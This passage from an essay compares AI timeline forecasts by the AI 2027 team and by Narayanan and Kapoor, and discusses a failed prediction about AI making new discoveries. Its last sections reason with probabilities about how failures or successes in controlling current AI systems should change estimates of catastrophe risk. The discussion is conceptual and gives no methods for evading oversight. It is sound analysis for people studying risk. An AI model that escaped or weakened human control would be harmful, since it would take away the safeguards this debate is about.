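Lifland and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing several methods. A simple extrapolation of recent trends points to 2027, and others give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. When they restrict their main model to futures that match METR's estimate, the median is as early as February 2027, but this calculation treats the estimate as correct. They acknowledge possible errors and invite corrections, but a reader who trusts METR's estimate less than they do should change their forecast by less.

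The November forecast also creates a near-term disagreement between the two teams. In 2025 all five agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. If they still give a superhuman AI researcher a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and their opponents give it 60%, its arrival would favor the opponents by 6 to 1, while its failure to arrive by then would favor Narayanan and Kapoor by 2.25 to 1.

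### New mathematics and a shared forecast

Another prediction in the joint essay soon failed. Both teams expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in autumn 2026 AI systems solved a series of open problems in mathematics.

Defenders of the prediction could say that mathematics is not science, or that the systems were not independent because people chose the problems. Either defense might be reasonable, but the essay defined neither word, so anyone can now choose the reading that suits them. Definitions agreed in 2025 would have prevented this. On an ordinary reading, a proof that nobody had found before is a discovery, and AI systems are unlikely to lose the ability to find such proofs by 2029.

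Both teams made the prediction, so its failure does not show which of them understands AI better. It would count in favor of whichever team had been less confident, but the essay gives no probabilities. The failure does show that opponents can agree on a prediction and still be wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor had said beforehand how they would treat such news. In 2025 they told readers that a sudden breakthrough should not make them doubt the idea of AI as normal technology, because it predicts slow effects on society even if capabilities advance quickly. They applied the same rule to news that seemed to support it. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, they said that this was no reason to accept their view. Their consistency is a point in their favor. But if no advance in capabilities can count against their view, only the pace of social change can, and that takes much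 longer to observe.

Their admission that they had underplayed the unevenness of AI's abilities also fits what happened in mathematics. Computers can check many proofs automatically, so AI might improve far faster in mathematics than in running an office. But they published the admission in mid-September to explain past errors, and their example was cybersecurity. It would have counted as a successful prediction only if it had named mathematics or stated which kinds of work AI would master next and which it would not.

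The *AI 2027* team made its largest revision in the same autumn. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report, not the mathematics, as the biggest single influence.

### Whether good news lowers concern

*AI 2027* later pushed back its forecast for powerful AI by several years. On its own view, a later arrival would give society more time to prepare, which should make catastrophe somewhat less likely. But the updates forecast when AI will reach each milestone, so they don't show whether the estimated risk of catastrophe fell. The clearest evidence that good news can lower concern still comes from the 2023 collaboration, in which events outside the project made several concerned participants less worried.

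Alexander argued that successful control of today's AI systems would reveal little about control of superhuman ones. One way to check this argument for one-sidedness is to ask whether a failure to control today's systems would reveal much. It can, because a company that fails at the easy task will probably fail at the hard one, while success at the easy task is weaker evidence of success at the hard one.

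Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. They think a serious failure of control in the next few years has a 50% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it is not. A failure would raise their estimate to 62.5%. If those years pass without one, their estimate should fall to about 16%. This is a smaller change than a failure would cause, but it is the more likely outcome, with a probability of 80%.

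A concerned researcher who became more worried after the Hugging Face incident should therefore be able to say how much a quiet year would have reassured them. Skeptics who took comfort from the limited damage should likewise be able to say how much worse it would have had to be to change their minds. Lifland and colleagues have published forecasts detailed enough to show when their predicted dates should change. Neither side has published similarly detailed forecasts of catastrophe itself.
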